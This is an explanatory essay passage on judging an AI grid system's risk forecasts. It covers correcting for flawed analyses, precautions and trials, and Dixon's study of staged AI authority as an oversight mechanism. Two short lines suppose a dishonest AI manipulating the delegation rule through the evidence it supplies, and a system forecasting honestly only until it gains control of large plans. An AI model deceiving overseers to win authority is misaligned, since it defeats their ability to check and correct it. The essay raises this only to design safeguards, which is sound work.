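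Suppose the grid system proposes another plan, which would save €2 million, and reports a one in a million risk of a national blackout costing €100 billion. If that figure is right, the expected cost of a blackout is €100,000. But if there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 1% risk of the blackout if it is, the expected cost rises to about €10 million, so the official should reject the plan.

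The same correction barely changes the estimated risk of the original plan. If a flawed analysis means a 5% risk, a 1% chance of a flaw raises the overall risk only from 1% to 1.04%. The correction matters more when flaws are common. With a 30% chance of a flaw, the overall risk is 2.2%, which is above the break-even point.

Ord and colleagues cite evidence on how often careful work goes wrong. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Another found that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. In a 1954 nuclear test, the designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

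One of their main examples is the safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York. The analysis put the risk of producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth at below 2 in a billion a year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a real flaw. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion a year, so a flawed argument can still reach a reassuring conclusion.

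Stating a smaller probability doesn't solve this problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Replacing 10⁻⁴⁰ with 10⁻²⁰ would make no practical difference, because the chance of a mistake in the physics is much larger than either.

When the stated risk is close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower, so an error in the estimate matters mainly because the true risk could be higher. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel.

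The hardest part is estimating the risk if the analysis is flawed, and they admit that for the Large Hadron Collider we have very little idea what that risk is. The grid official has more to go on. If the system's analysis were worthless, the official could still estimate the risk from how often similar plans have caused blackouts.

### Needing less precision

The official may be able to change the plan so that it is worth approving at any plausible risk. The table shows the plan's average value with different precautions, assuming that a failed reserve leaves the full cost of a blackout.

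| Precaution | Value at a 0.5% risk | Value at a 5% risk | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +€1.5 million | −€3 million | 2% |
| Operators reverse the switching in time to stop four out of five blackouts | +€1.9 million | +€1 million | 10% |
| A €1 million reserve stops nine out of ten blackouts | +€0.95 million | +€0.5 million | 10% |
| Try the plan in one district, with a twentieth of the savings and losses | +€75,000 | −€150,000 | 2% |

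With either of the middle two precautions, the official can approve the plan without knowing whether the risk is 0.5% or 5%. The reserve costs more than it saves if the true risk is 0.5%, so it works like insurance against a bad forecast. Both precautions rely on other forecasts, such as how often the reserve will start. Engineers can test those forecasts more easily than the forecast of the plan's blackout risk, though a reserve that starts reliably on a test bench might still fail in a heatwave.

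A district trial makes it much cheaper to learn about the risk, though it doesn't change the break-even point. At a 5% risk, the first blackout would come after 20 evenings on average, and the city would have lost €3 million by then instead of €60 million. The trial could miss faults that appear only when the whole city's network is under strain.

An independent forecast can also catch mistakes. Suppose the system and an engineering model each fail to flag 20% of dangerous plans and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, and the official approves only plans that neither flags. If their errors are independent, only 4% of dangerous plans are approved, but the official also refuses 19% of safe ones. The protection is much weaker if both were fitted to the same load records.

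### Authority that grows with the evidence

Instead of approving or rejecting each plan separately, the city could give the system more authority as its accuracy becomes clearer. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, studies this idea with simulated investments. At each step, the investor combines the AI's recommendation with one from an independently tested reference method:

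action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

A rule sets α, the AI's share of authority, between 0 and 1. It lowers α when the evidence is uncertain, changes abruptly or points to large losses, and raises it when the evidence improves. The AI can't raise its share just by reporting more confidence.

Dixon ran 500 simulations for each of four kinds of AI. The table gives the average yearly growth of the investment and its largest fall from a peak.

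| AI | Growth, reference only | Growth, AI only | Growth, staged authority | Largest fall, AI only | Largest fall, staged authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% | 34.8% | 12.5% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.1% | 9.9% |
| "Perfect" | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 14.5% | 10.1% |

Staged authority prevented most of the damage from the bad and fragile AIs, but it also gave up much of the benefit of the good ones. At these rates, €100 would grow to €235 in ten years with the perfect AI in full control, and to €181 with staged authority.

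Dixon also compared the rule with five simpler ones. The rule came first for three of the four kinds of AI on a score that penalises giving authority to a risky AI, but it is designed to avoid much the same thing. When Dixon ranked the rules by investment return relative to risk, the rule's average rank was no better than a simple confidence threshold's.

The results were less encouraging in a replay of historical market data. As Dixon artificially improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the AI's share of authority rose from 26% to 76%, as intended, but the investment's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. In a separate test with the most reliable AI, the ratio was 0.39 with staged authority and 1.56 with the AI in full control. These results show that sensible-looking changes in authority don't necessarily improve outcomes, though they come from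 one market history and don't show that the idea fails in general.

Dixon's finding that reported confidence has no effect on authority is true by construction, because the test changed only the reported confidence and held the rule's other inputs fixed. A dishonest AI could still influence the rule, because it also supplies the probabilities that the rule treats as evidence.

A grid operator can't close 40% of a switch the way an investor can follow 40% of a recommendation, so the city could instead limit the size of the plans the system may carry out alone. It might start with plans whose failure would cost at most €1 million, then raise the limit to €10 million and finally €100 million. If each of the two increases required 150 evenings without a failure, a system with a true failure risk of 1% per evening would have only a 5% chance of reaching the €100 million limit without a failure.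 The city can tolerate more failures at the lowest level, where five in 525 evenings would cost at most €5 million.

Success with small plans is only partial evidence about large ones, which may fail in different ways. A system that wanted control of the large plans could also forecast honestly until it had that control.

### What caution costs

An official who refuses every doubtful plan will turn down some good ones and never find out which they were. Suppose the plan could run every evening, and its true risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%. Refusing it avoids an average loss of €750,000 on the first evening. But if the risk is really 0.5%, the city gives up €1.5 million every evening.

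The official could instead run the plan and stop at the first blackout. After 15 evenings without one, the lower risk is about twice as likely as the higher one, which is just enough to make the plan worth continuing. Those first 15 evenings cost about €5 million on average, or about €260,000 if the city tries the plan in a single district. If the risk is 0.5%, the full plan would earn back the €5 million in four more evenings. A real official would have to consider more than two possible risks, but when a plan can run every evening, a limited trial can easily be better than refusing it permanently.

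Trials help much less with rare, large actions. The city might have to decide only once in ten years whether to disconnect from the national grid, so collecting 150 comparable cases would take 1,500 years. The official would have to rely on engineering analysis, simulations and any available precautions. Following the operators' existing emergency procedure instead of the system's advice wouldn't avoid the problem, because that procedure also depends on forecasts that nobody has had many chances to check.
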